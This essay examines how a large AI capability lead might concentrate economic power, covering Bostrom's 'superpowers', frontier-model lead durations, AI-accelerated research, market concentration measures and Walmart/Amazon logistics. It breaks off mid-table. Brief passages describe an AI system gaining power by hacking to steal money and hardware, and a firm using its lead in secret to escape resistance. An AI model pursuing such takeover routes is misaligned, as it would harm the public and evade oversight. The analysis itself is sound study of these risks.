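# How a large lead in AI could concentrate economic power through business strategy, supply chains, trading and hacking

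## How a lead in AI could turn into economic power

A company or state with much better artificial intelligence (AI) than its rivals might use that advantage to make money, and use the money to gain power. It could plan its strategy better, run its supply chains more cheaply, out-trade other investors or break into other people's computer systems. Discussions of this usually start from *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six "superpowers", the skills that would matter most to an AI system trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, lists them as intelligence amplification (the system's improvement of its own abilities), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Economic productivity would earn the money for everything else, hacking would let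 the system steal money, hardware and infrastructure, and strategizing would help it achieve distant goals and overcome opposition.

Bostrom counted a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. He defined a decisive strategic advantage just as strictly, as technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by the research organisation Forethought, quotes this definition in discussing economic routes to such an advantage.

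Commercial leads are far smaller than what Bostrom calls a superpower, yet a retailer whose AI forecasts demand ten per cent better than its competitors' AI may well take their customers. Bostrom's chapter is also about an AI system that acts for itself, whereas the economic question is mostly about the people who own, rent or command one.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, disputed the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. He pointed out that brains grew a great deal before modern humans appeared, without any such effect. A supercomputer may be to a person as an elephant is to a mouse, more intelligent but not correspondingly more powerful. The objection is strong for economic power, because intelligence earns nothing until someone combines it with customers, warehouses, capital or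 access to a market, and other people control most of those.

### What counts as a lead, and what counts as power

A capability lead is the margin by which one actor's AI does a task better, faster or more cheaply than the best AI its rivals can use, whoever invented it. If a developer builds the best frontier model (one of the most capable general AI models at a given time) and sells it to every bank in New York on the same terms, no bank gains a lead over another. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a summary of Bostrom's previous chapter, notes that the copies of an AI program could together be worth more than all human effort and still give nobody a strategic advantage, because different parties control different copies. She adds that control of new technologies usually ends up divided this way.

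Economic power is the ability to set prices or terms, exclude rivals, or command resources on a scale others cannot match. High profits alone are not enough, because a small firm can have a 60% profit margin and still have no influence over anyone else's prices.

One reason profits stay small is limited capacity, which is the most money an advantage can earn in a market before further use makes it unprofitable. Suppose a trading firm's AI finds a group of shares that are 1 per cent too cheap. The firm's own buying pushes the price up, which traders call price impact, and every $100 million of purchases adds 0.1 percentage points to the average price the firm pays.

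- With $100 million the firm gains 0.9 per cent, or $0.9 million.
- With $500 million it gains 0.5 per cent, or $2.5 million.
- With $1 billion it gains nothing.

This edge can earn at most $2.5 million, however much money is borrowed to trade on it. Better AI would raise that limit. If the model found shares that were 2 per cent too cheap, the edge would double and the maximum profit would quadruple to $10 million, on a stake of $1 billion.

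Leads also shrink through diffusion, the spread of a capability to rivals. Rivals may buy the capability, copy it, hire the people who built it, steal it or discover it themselves. Forethought describes several less obvious routes. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it included a graph of performance against the computing power used for the answer. Forethought believes that even this limited disclosure made similar systems far easier to reproduce. Customers who buy access to a model can train their own models on its output, and buyers of a chip or robot can take it apart to learn how it works. A developer can also publish a model's trained parameters, which makes it an open-weight model that anyone with the hardware can run.

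Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who contributed a dissenting note to KatjaGrace's summary, thinks new technologies normally spread. A technology becomes more useful as it is deployed more widely, so a small group that has one usually does best by selling or leasing it to everyone else. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world by itself, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. That estimate applies only to world dominance, but a group with a much smaller lead has the same reason to sell, and doing so often helps to end its lead.

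The reinvestment loop works in the other direction, as profits from a lead buy computing power, talent or equipment that widen it. A Forethought essay sketches how an AI company that gets temporarily ahead could buy up most of the world's AI computing power, either because its superior demonstrations attract more investment or because its better algorithms get more out of each chip. If the loop continued long enough, the firm would outgrow the world economy, which the essay rates as plausible but unlikely.

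### Who holds a lead, and who pays for it

The holder of a lead may be a model's developer, a firm that buys access to the model, or a state.

A developer can choose between selling its best model and keeping it. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that companies already deploy some models without releasing them to the public, and that access to the best models could become much narrower if capabilities grow more dangerous or competition weakens. A firm that buys access has a less secure advantage, because its rivals can usually buy the same model soon afterwards, and the developer can raise the price or end the contract. Any advantage the buyer keeps must come from things the developer does not sell, such as the buyer's own data, premises and staff.

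States can tax, legislate and forbid exports, which no company can do, but they are also less united than companies. Forethought notes that if the United States led in AI, American firms would compete to sell their products abroad, and a government that wanted to keep the lead at home would have to block sales that made the country richer. It sees the existing export controls on AI chips as a start, but expects that anything much more thorough would take a large, coordinated effort.

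Having the best AI does not guarantee the largest share of the proceeds, because the number of sellers can matter as much as the quality of what they sell. In one of Forethought's examples, American AI systems tell workers in German factories how to build new machines with their existing equipment. If a single company sells such AI, it can charge monopoly prices and take most of the gain. If several companies compete, the German factory owners might keep most of it.

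A leader in AI can gain by producing more cheaply, by winning existing wealth from others, or by excluding or robbing rivals. Cheaper production creates wealth. Suppose every firm in an industry makes a product for $100 and sells it for about that, until AI cuts one firm's cost to $90. If that firm charges $95, then on each sale the customer saves $5, the firm makes $5, and $10 worth of labour and materials becomes free for other uses. When rivals get equally good AI, competition drives the price towards $90, so the new wealth remains but nearly all of it goes to customers.

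A transfer creates no such saving, because the gain comes at someone else's expense. When a trader with a better forecast pays $50 for a share that will be worth $51 tomorrow, the seller misses out on the dollar that the trader makes. Such trades are legal and do some good by moving prices closer to what shares are worth.

Exclusion and theft can bring gains without a better product. A supplier can practise foreclosure, which means refusing its rivals an input they need or giving them a worse version of it. Competition law allows this in some circumstances and forbids it in others. On theft, one reader in the discussion under KatjaGrace's summary argued that a project able to steal faster than the world economy grows could come to dominate it without producing anything. Christiano answered that AI looks better suited to production than to conflict, and that a dominant firm would be likelier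 to have its own assets confiscated than to get away with taking everyone else's. He was writing in 2014 and reasoning from general principles, but his answer reflects a real difference between the sources of gain. Unlike customers who buy a cheaper product, people who lose their savings to a hacker have a strong reason to stop the person profiting from them.

### Size, capacity, duration, and who can stop it

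Four questions decide what any particular lead is worth:

1. How large is the advantage over the best alternative that rivals have?
2. How much money can it reach?
3. How long does it last?
4. Who can stop it?

A firm's lead in AI is best measured against the AI that a competitor could be using. Firms tend to compare their AI with having no AI at all, which makes the lead easy to overstate. How much a firm can earn from its lead also depends on the size of the market. Even a perfect forecast of the price of a rarely traded share is worth little, while a saving of one per cent on groceries applies to an enormous volume of sales.

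The total value of an edge depends on how long it lasts as well as how much it earns each year. An edge worth $10 billion a year yields about $3.3 billion if it lasts four months ($10 billion × 4/12), while one worth $2 billion a year yields $20 billion if it lasts a decade. Four months is short but plausible, since the historical gaps between leading and following projects that KatjaGrace reports from Bostrom's book run from a few months to a few years.

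The effect of the $3.3 billion depends on how the firm uses it. If the firm pays it out to shareholders, they are richer but its rivals are no worse off. If it buys something that outlasts the edge, such as data centres, a distribution network or a competitor, the firm may keep its position after the AI that earned the money has become ordinary. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate of $480 million for training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, so the money would cover almost seven such training runs. The same sum also gives a rough test for the reinvestment loop. An edge of $10 billion a year earns about $830 million a month. If staying ahead for one more month costs less than that, the firm can fund it from those earnings; otherwise it needs outside money or loses its lead.

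Regulators, courts, suppliers, customers and market operators might be able to stop a lead in AI from turning into economic power. In the online discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one reader worried about a share-trading AI that gathered trillions of dollars for its owners. Another replied that the world would sooner shut the stock markets for good, and that anyone who wanted shares would then have to turn up in person and sign on paper. These comments are guesses, but trading profits do depend on other people keeping the market open and continuing to trade in it. 80,000 Hours expects people who hold power today to fight hard against newcomers "if they are able to tell what's going on", so a company that uses its lead in secret may avoid this resistance for a while.

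### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities start from market shares, each firm's percentage of the sales in a market. To sum up the shares in one number they use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI): square each firm's share and add the results. For four firms with 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market,

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

Squaring gives large firms extra weight. Four equal firms would score only 2,500, a monopoly scores the maximum of 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. For this market, that number is 3.3.

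The US Department of Justice's definition, *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, sets the threshold for a "highly concentrated" market at 1,800 points. A market with seven firms can reach that threshold. In an example from ProMarket's *An Explainer on How Market Concentration Is Measured* (2024), one firm has 30 per cent of the market, three have 15 per cent each, two have 10 per cent each and one has 5 per cent. US agencies presume that a merger in a highly concentrated market is likely to enhance market power if it adds more than 100 points. If the firms with 20 and 10 per cent in the first example merged, the index would rise by 400 points, to 3,400. These thresholds come from the 2023 merger guidelines, which the agencies chose to keep under the second Trump administration, according to The Global Legal Post.

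The index describes one market at one moment. It does not show whether the biggest firm gained its 40 per cent share through better service or sabotage, or how soon the firm might lose it. It can also miss a rich firm altogether, because a trader that makes billions across hundreds of markets may have a small share of each.

A cruder way to measure a firm's power over the whole economy is to compare its size with gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. According to 80,000 Hours, no company earns as much as 1 per cent of world GDP. It gives the example of Walmart, whose revenue of $680 billion was about 0.6 per cent of a world GDP of $110 trillion. Amazon has since passed Walmart, with annual revenue of $716.9 billion to Walmart's $713.2 billion (Estrada, 2026), but the proportion is almost unchanged. Even this comparison overstates the companies'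 share of the economy, because a retailer's revenue includes what it paid for the goods it sells, while GDP counts only the value added at each stage.

The largest companies' share of the world economy looks smaller when measured by profit. According to Fortune (2026), the world's 500 largest companies took in $43.1 trillion in 2025 and made $3.39 trillion in profit, which is about 3 per cent of world GDP, using the same $110 trillion figure. An AI edge worth $10 billion a year would equal roughly 0.3 per cent of those profits and less than 0.01 per cent of world GDP.

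## The race between model developers: how long a lead lasts

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and for almost a year no rival had a general-purpose model as good. Since then, the lead has moved between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their race is a good first case because outsiders run the same tests on every major model and the release dates are public.

### Who has led, and for how long

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Results on harder benchmarks are more informative about a model's ability, and Epoch infers each benchmark's difficulty statistically from models tested on several benchmarks. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. When the index launched,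 a 5-point increase corresponded roughly to a doubling of a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

GPT-4 led on this index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then through June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest of these leads, at 98 days. Epoch measures each lead from one record-setting release to the next.

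Seven weeks is how long a model leads, and a developer often replaces its own model at the top. The spells look much longer when worked out by company, from the release dates in a later table by Epoch AI:

| Developer | Took the lead with | Lost it on | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, 29 February 2024 | 9 April 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, 9 April 2024 | 20 June 2024 | 72 |
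| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 June 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, 12 September 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 200 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 31 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | o3, 16 April 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 216 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | 9 June 2026 | 180 |

OpenAI led for 668 of these 831 days, or about 80 per cent. The lead passed between companies nine times, counting when GPT-4 lost it and when Anthropic regained it with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 such changes by November 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 held the record.

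Some of these changes are too small to matter commercially. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, but each score is uncertain by several points. Epoch also recalculates old scores as new results arrive. In its data from May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro takes a narrow lead in February 2026, which would split OpenAI's last period in the lead into two. Still, only these three companies appear in the list, and a buyer who stayed with OpenAI would have had the best model, or one close to it, nearly the whole time.

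### How far behind the followers are

Customers can switch suppliers when another developer takes the lead, but the supplier still sets the price. Open-weight models put a firmer limit on what a leader can charge. Epoch AI measured how far these models lag behind the leader. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the overall leader was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch found for January 2023 to October 2025.

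Epoch's test favours followers, because it counts a follower as level with an old leader if the follower scores higher in at least 5 per cent of statistical resamples. If Epoch required a higher score outright, the lag would be six months. The average gap of 8 points implies a similar lag, since a frontier that rises by 14 points a year takes nearly seven months to cover that distance. Epoch adds that even these figures may understate the gap, because open-weight developers seem to tune their models more heavily to public benchmarks and the leading closed developers do not release everything they have.

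Epoch AI has published no newer general figure, but its later results on particular skills fit the longer estimates. Its *Open-weight models* page lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly in September 2026, and a similar lag on cybersecurity tasks in October. The best recent open-weight releases have come closer to the frontier. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 in July 2026, a little over four months after the frontier passed that level on 5 March.

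Epoch AI found that from 2023 on, Chinese developers, whether or not they published their models' parameters, trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. Epoch AI also found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. A leading company that stops improving therefore has at most about a year before customers can run something comparable on their own machines.

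### How followers catch up

Learning that an approach works is often what helps rivals soonest. GPT-4 showed that a much larger model would be much better, but copying it required an enormous training run. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, more than a year passed before an open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, matched it. OpenAI's first reasoning models, the o1 series, depended more on a new training method than on more computing power. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable open-weight reasoning model, although it did not fully catch up.

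A follower can avoid much of the trial and error that the leader went through by training on the output of the leader's model, which is known as distillation. The leader can ban customers it suspects of doing this, but it cannot keep its model's answers from every follower while selling them to the public. Followers cannot distill a model that the leader keeps entirely in-house, because they have no access to its answers.

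Knowledge also spreads when researchers change employers. They cannot legally take the code, but they remember which approaches failed, and avoiding those experiments saves months of computing time. It is hard to say how much of the catching up comes from staff moves and how much from distillation, because the companies that lose researchers and those that copy outputs have little reason to publish the details.

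The remaining route is to buy more computing power, and a follower may need less of it than the leader did. DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 149 on Epoch's index in April 2026, about eight months after GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch's estimates imply that DeepSeek's model took roughly a seventh as much computing power as GPT-5, though Epoch labels its GPT-5 estimate "speculative". If a follower can reach last year's frontier with so much less computing power, it is difficult for the leader to recover its costs over a long period.

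### What a constant lag is worth

Whether a delay of four months matters depends on how fast the leader is improving. If the time horizon doubles every *D* months and a follower is *L* months behind, the leader's model can handle tasks 2^(*L*/*D*) times as long as the follower's. Globaia gives a doubling time of 129 days, a little over four months, for the period since 2023. At a doubling time of four months, the leader's model can handle tasks twice as long as the follower's if the follower is four months behind, and eight times as long if it is twelve months behind.

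| Time horizon doubles every | Follower 4 months behind | Follower 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 8 times |
| 2 months | 4 times | 64 times |

Faster progress widens a lead in capability even when followers copy as quickly as before. Suppose a follower is four months behind the leader, and the length of task that models can do doubles every four months. When the leader's model can do 16-hour tasks, the follower's can do 8-hour tasks. If the length instead doubles every two months, the follower's model can do only 4-hour tasks when the leader's reaches 16 hours.

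If one model can handle jobs several times longer than a rival can, its developer won't necessarily earn several times as much. A customer whose jobs take 2 hours may pay nothing extra for a model that can manage 16-hour jobs, and a customer with a two-day job may find both models useless. The leader's advantage is largest for work that only its model can do at a price the customer will pay. Measurements of the job length a model can manage also become unreliable above 16 hours, so nobody knows the exact ratio between the newest models.

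### Why leads might lengthen

Developing a model costs the same whether ten people use it or a billion. Training Grok 4 cost an estimated $480 million. To recover that sum, a developer with 10 million paying customers would need $48 from each, while one with 100 million would need only $4.80. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argued that these economies of scale and the savings from using one model for many purposes could push the market towards concentration, although they described the competition at the time as fierce. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also treated the future of these markets as uncertain in *Artificial intelligence, data and competition* (2024), and named access to data and computing power among the risks to competition.

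High fixed costs reduce the number of companies that can afford to compete with the leader. If ten companies are seriously trying to catch up, one of them is likely to find the leader's method soon, but if only two are trying, it could take longer. Companies also have less reason to undercut one another when there are fewer of them. High fixed costs do not by themselves help the leader stay ahead of the second-place company, which may be just as rich.

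Scarce chips have a more direct effect, because a follower may know how to build a better model but lack the chips to train it or serve it to customers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply, even though the largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release. In such a market, a developer with long-term chip contracts has an advantage that rivals cannot quickly overcome through better research. But part of the profit goes to the companies that make and rent out the chips, so the owner of the best model may not gain the most.

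In its simplest form, the reinvestment loop uses revenue to pay for more chips. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue was growing about 10-fold a year and OpenAI's 3- to 4-fold, during a period when OpenAI led Epoch's index most of the time. Anthropic started from a smaller base, which makes fast growth easier, but the loop was strengthening a challenger as well as the leader.

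### AI that speeds up AI research

The strongest reason to expect longer leads is that a better model might help its owner build the next one sooner. If rivals can use only weaker models for their research, they would fall further behind with each generation.

Anthropic has published a measure of how much of the work of making its models is done by its model Claude. Globaia recounts that the company divided this work into 378 kinds of task and rated Claude's share of each. Claude "led" 1 per cent of the work in March 2026 and 26 per cent in August, meaning that it took a high-level request and did most of the task before a person approved the result. No part of the work was fully automated. Claude itself produced the ratings, but they matched staff ratings exactly 59 per cent of the time, while two staff members rating the same task matched 35 per cent of the time.

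How much AI speeds up research depends partly on the tasks it doesn't speed up. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the researcher can finish at most twice as many projects, because the other half of the work takes as long as before. Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation nonprofit METR, used a model of this kind to examine what Anthropic's rising output of code implies for its research, though he was giving a personal view. The same reasoning explains why staff can feel a much larger productivity gain than their company gets. In informal polls at Anthropic, users of its best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but METR considered those answers very weak evidence.

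Anthropic estimated a company-wide speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and about 1.7 times in that for Haiku 5.5, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a higher figure. After 11 weeks of examining internal data and interviewing staff, METR's researchers concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, its progress rose from about 15 points a year to about 29, a factor of 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

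METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up by October. METR had been critical of Anthropic in May, when it found that the company's earlier report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey (METR, 2026).

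The estimate of a doubling is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR considered two explanations for the lower number. Other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to these tests, in which case 1.4 is too low. Or Anthropic may have been behind in 2025 and spent part of the following year catching up, in which case some of its apparent acceleration is ordinary diffusion.

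If the rate of progress has really doubled, but only at Anthropic, then Anthropic gains 29 points a year while its rivals gain 15. Its lead grows by nearly 5 points every four months, or about one doubling of the time horizon by Epoch's old rule of thumb. If rivals speed up equally, which is likely if they have similar models, the lead stays the same in months but grows in points. A follower four months behind would be almost 10 points behind instead of 5.

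How long a lead lasts also depends on whether the speed-up feeds on itself. A lab might take twelve months to double its research speed. If each further doubling needs the same amount of research, the next takes six months and the one after that takes three. If each needs twice as much research as the last, every doubling takes twelve months. If each needs four times as much, the second takes two years and each later one takes longer still. METR saw no clear bottleneck for the next twelve months, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had little confidence in that conclusion because it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times. The data fit a single jump in speed and a continuing feedback loop equally well.

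### Leads that rankings do not show

METR's result depends on models that nobody outside Anthropic could use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. thezvi points out that without these models, one could still argue that the rate of progress had not changed apart from a single jump.

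Public rankings date a model from its release, so they can show the wrong company in the lead. Suppose company A finishes a model in January and releases it in July, while company B finishes a slightly weaker one in April and releases it in May. The rankings show B leading in May and June, although A already has the better model and can use it for research for six months before releasing it. A company may hold a model back for safety, as Anthropic did when it gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos, or because it gains more from using its chips for its own research than for serving customers.

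Secrecy about methods protects such a lead further. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". His explanation is plausible, but the redactions mean outsiders must largely take METR's word for the size of the speed-up.

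A developer earns no subscription revenue from a model it keeps inside the company. It will withhold the model for longer if the model's help with research is worth more than the lost sales, or if a rival could learn too much from the model's answers. Competitors face the same choice and may have unreleased models of their own, so even the company with the best model cannot be sure that it is ahead.

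## Walmart and Amazon: how better logistics became market share

Walmart built its lead in logistics with computers far weaker than today's and kept it for decades, whereas AI developers now tend to lose the lead within months. The histories of Walmart and, later, Amazon are the best evidence of what happens when one firm gets better than its rivals at predicting demand and supplying goods to meet it.

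### How Walmart cut its costs

Walmart opened its first store in 1962 and spread outwards from Bentonville, Arkansas. It nearly always put new stores close to existing ones instead of jumping to a distant region and filling the gap later. The economist Thomas Holmes calls the resulting savings economies of density. In the Minneapolis Fed's *Thomas J. Holmes on Wal-Mart's location strategy*, he gives the example of a delivery truck that can supply several stores in one trip if they are close together.

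Clustering also keeps stores near a distribution centre, a large warehouse that receives goods from suppliers and sends them on. More than 80 per cent of what Walmart sold went through its own centres. Holmes (2008), in *The Diffusion of Wal-Mart and Economies of Density*, counted how many it had:

| End of | Stores | General distribution centres | Food distribution centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
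| 1979 | 258 | 2 | 0 |
| 1989 | 1,340 | 10 | 0 |
| 1999 | 2,470 | 28 | 9 |
| 2005 | 3,176 | 43 | 35 |

From 1987 Walmart linked every store to its headquarters in Bentonville through what was then the largest private satellite network in the United States. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) describes how this let headquarters see sales of each product in real time. In 1991 the company added Retail Link, a system that automatically wrote restocking orders for each store and shared live sales data with suppliers. Managers at headquarters, not in the stores, chose what each store would carry. The data was useful because Walmart's warehouses were close enough to its stores to restock them quickly. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Walmart restocked its shelves with American flags the same day.

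Walmart keeps its logistics costs secret, so Holmes worked out the value of store density from what the company gave up to get it. Nearby stores take customers from each other, and he could estimate those lost sales from store-level sales figures and census data.

If Walmart chose a site that earned $100,000 a year less than an alternative but was 50 miles nearer to a distribution centre, each mile must have been worth at least $2,000 a year to it. If it chose another site that earned $150,000 a year more than an alternative but was 30 miles farther from a distribution centre, each mile was worth at most $5,000 a year. Holmes made about 160,000 comparisons of this kind by swapping the opening dates of pairs of stores and assuming that, on average, Walmart's actual order was more profitable.

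Holmes (2008) found that, for Walmart stores that opened in the 1990s, being one mile nearer to a distribution centre saved between $1,780 and $5,190 a year. Holmes (2011) is a revised version with the same title, and lecture slides on it, *The Diffusion of Wal-Mart and the Economies of Density*, give an estimate of around $3,500. Using the 2008 range, being 100 miles nearer would save a store $178,000 to $519,000 a year. A daily round trip of 200 miles at $1.20 a mile costs $87,600 a year, so trucking explains less than half of even the lower figure. Holmes thinks much of the rest is the value of restocking quickly when demand changes.

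If every Walmart store had been 100 miles further from its warehouses in 2005, the company would have paid between $0.9 billion and $2.6 billion more a year. This estimate counts each supercenter twice, because it needs both groceries and general goods. The extra cost equals 0.4 to 1.2 per cent of the stores' sales of about $224 billion. According to figures Holmes took from Walmart's annual reports, the company kept about 7 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for goods and running the business, so the extra cost would have taken between 6 and 17 per cent of what it kept.

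Holmes also checked his estimate against Walmart's decisions to build warehouses. On average, a new warehouse cut the total distance between stores and their warehouses by 5,809 miles, and he put its fixed costs very roughly at $18 million a year. This suggests that Walmart built when saving a mile was worth about $3,100 a year. The two methods agree well, but both assume that Walmart chose sensibly, and neither includes competitors' stores. Some of the saving may also come from easier management or word of mouth among customers.

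### What happened to Walmart's rivals

Kmart also opened its first store in 1962 and grew much faster at first. It had more than 2,200 stores by the early 1990s, but Walmart overtook it as the largest discount retailer in 1991. *What Happens When Wal-Mart Comes to Town* (Jia, 2008) covers competition between the two chains in 2,065 American counties with average populations between 5,000 and 64,000. From 1988 to 1997, the proportion of these counties with a Walmart rose from 32 to 48 per cent, while the proportion with a Kmart fell from 21 to 19 per cent.

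Jia had no data on prices or individual stores' sales, so she inferred profits from firms' decisions to open, stay or close. In her model, small shops first open without expecting the chains to arrive. Kmart and Walmart then choose their locations across all the counties at once, and each gains when its own stores are near one another. Finally, existing small shops decide whether to stay open, and new ones decide whether to enter.

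She found that a nearby Kmart hurt Walmart's profits much more in 1988 than in 1997, while the damage a Walmart did to Kmart grew. Both chains had more than 2,000 stores by the end of the period, but economies of scale were less important for Kmart than for Walmart, so size alone evidently did not bring the savings. Kmart also spent years on a failed expansion into specialist shops, so logistics does not fully explain Walmart's victory.

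The number of small shops was already falling before Walmart reached most of these counties. The average county had 4.75 discount stores with fewer than 20 employees in 1978, 3.79 in 1988 and 3.46 in 1997. Jia attributes 37 to 55 per cent of the net decline from 1988 to 1997 to Walmart's expansion. The counties lost about 680 of these stores in total over that period, so Walmart would account for 250 to 375 of them, or roughly one for each county it newly entered. The economist Emek Basker's estimate, reported in the magazine Choices, is larger: a new Walmart displaced an average of four small retailers within five years. Much of the difference may be because Basker looked at small retailers generally, while Jia looked only at general merchandise stores.

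Larger rivals often survived on lower profits. *Entry of Wal-Mart Supercenters and Supermarkets' Profit Margins*, a study of Dallas and Fort Worth, estimates that the arrival of Walmart supercenters cut supermarkets' profit margins on milk by about 50 per cent on average. When competition reduces margins like this, much of the profit that supermarkets lose goes to their customers through lower prices.

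Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest retailers' share of sales nationwide rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent today. Even so, four firms with 10 per cent each would add only 400 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, far below the "highly concentrated" threshold. A county with one large store and no close alternative can be much more concentrated, because few people will travel far to save money on household goods.

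### How a better forecast lowers costs

A retailer that could predict its sales perfectly would need only enough stock to last until the next delivery. Since it can't, it holds some extra, called safety stock. The standard formula is

safety stock = *z* × *σ* × √*L*

where *z* is a service factor that depends on how rarely the retailer wants to run out, *σ* is the typical error in its forecast of one week's sales, and *L* is the lead time, the number of weeks between placing an order and receiving it. The square root appears because errors in different weeks partly cancel out. If they are independent, the error over four weeks is only twice the error over one.

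A retailer that wants to avoid running out in 95 per cent of its ordering cycles uses a *z* of 1.65. If its forecast is typically wrong by 1,000 units a week and deliveries take four weeks, it needs 1.65 × 1,000 × √4 = 3,300 units of safety stock. AI can reduce the forecast error, and halving it would halve the stock, to 1,650. Nearby warehouses reduce the lead time, but halving that would cut the stock only to about 2,330, and the retailer would have to get deliveries down to one week to reach 1,650.

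If each unit costs $20, and storing and financing stock costs 25 per cent of its value a year, the better forecast saves 1,650 × $20 × 0.25 = $8,250 a year. For a retailer that sells 5,000 units a week at $25 each, that is about 0.13 per cent of annual sales. The retailer could instead keep all 3,300 units and run out about once in 2,000 cycles rather than once in 20, which might win it more customers. Better forecasts also reduce clearance sales and wasted deliveries. Even so, a retailer's forecasting model can be twice as accurate as a rival's without making its goods noticeably cheaper.

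### Amazon's forecasts and robots

Amazon sells far more products than any Walmart store can hold, so it has more to forecast and more data to do it with. *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Patrick Bajari and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the extra data helped, using Amazon's own weekly sales forecasts. A longer sales history for a product made forecasts more accurate, with diminishing returns. In most categories, adding more products made almost no difference. Forecasts also improved over the years even with the same amount of data, which suggests that Amazon's models and technology were getting better.

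These results weaken the idea that a retailer's lead in forecasting grows automatically with its catalogue. In theory, the forecasting error caused by having too little data shrinks with the square root of the length of the sales history. Four years of sales would halve this error compared with one year, but halving it again would take sixteen. A rival that has sold the same product for several years therefore already has most of the benefit. Bajari worked for Amazon, which had an interest in playing down the advantages of big data, but an outsider could hardly have obtained the same figures.

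Amazon's warehouses may be harder to match. In 2012 Amazon paid $775 million for Kiva Systems, whose robots carry shelves of goods to workers, and it later stopped supplying the robots to other retailers. In 2025 it said it had deployed its millionth robot and that DeepFleet, an AI model that directs the robots, would make their travel 10 per cent more efficient. It also claimed that a new forecasting model had improved regional forecasts for millions of popular items by 20 per cent.

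These are company claims, and Amazon compared the new systems with its own older ones, not with the best systems its rivals could buy. If the second claim means that errors fell by 20 per cent, Amazon could hold 20 per cent less safety stock of those items without running out more often. A 10 per cent improvement in robot travel would lower the cost of a parcel by much less than 10 per cent, because Amazon still pays for packing, vans and drivers.

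### What a lower cost is worth

How much market share a firm gains from lower costs depends on how it competes. In the simplest model of competition in quantities, two firms each decide how much to produce, and the price in dollars is 100 minus their total output. Each firm makes the most profit by producing half of what remains after subtracting its own unit cost and the other firm's output from 100. When both do so, each produces

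(100 − 2 × own cost + rival's cost) / 3.

| Leader's cost | Rival's cost | Price | Leader's share | Leader's profit | Rival's profit |
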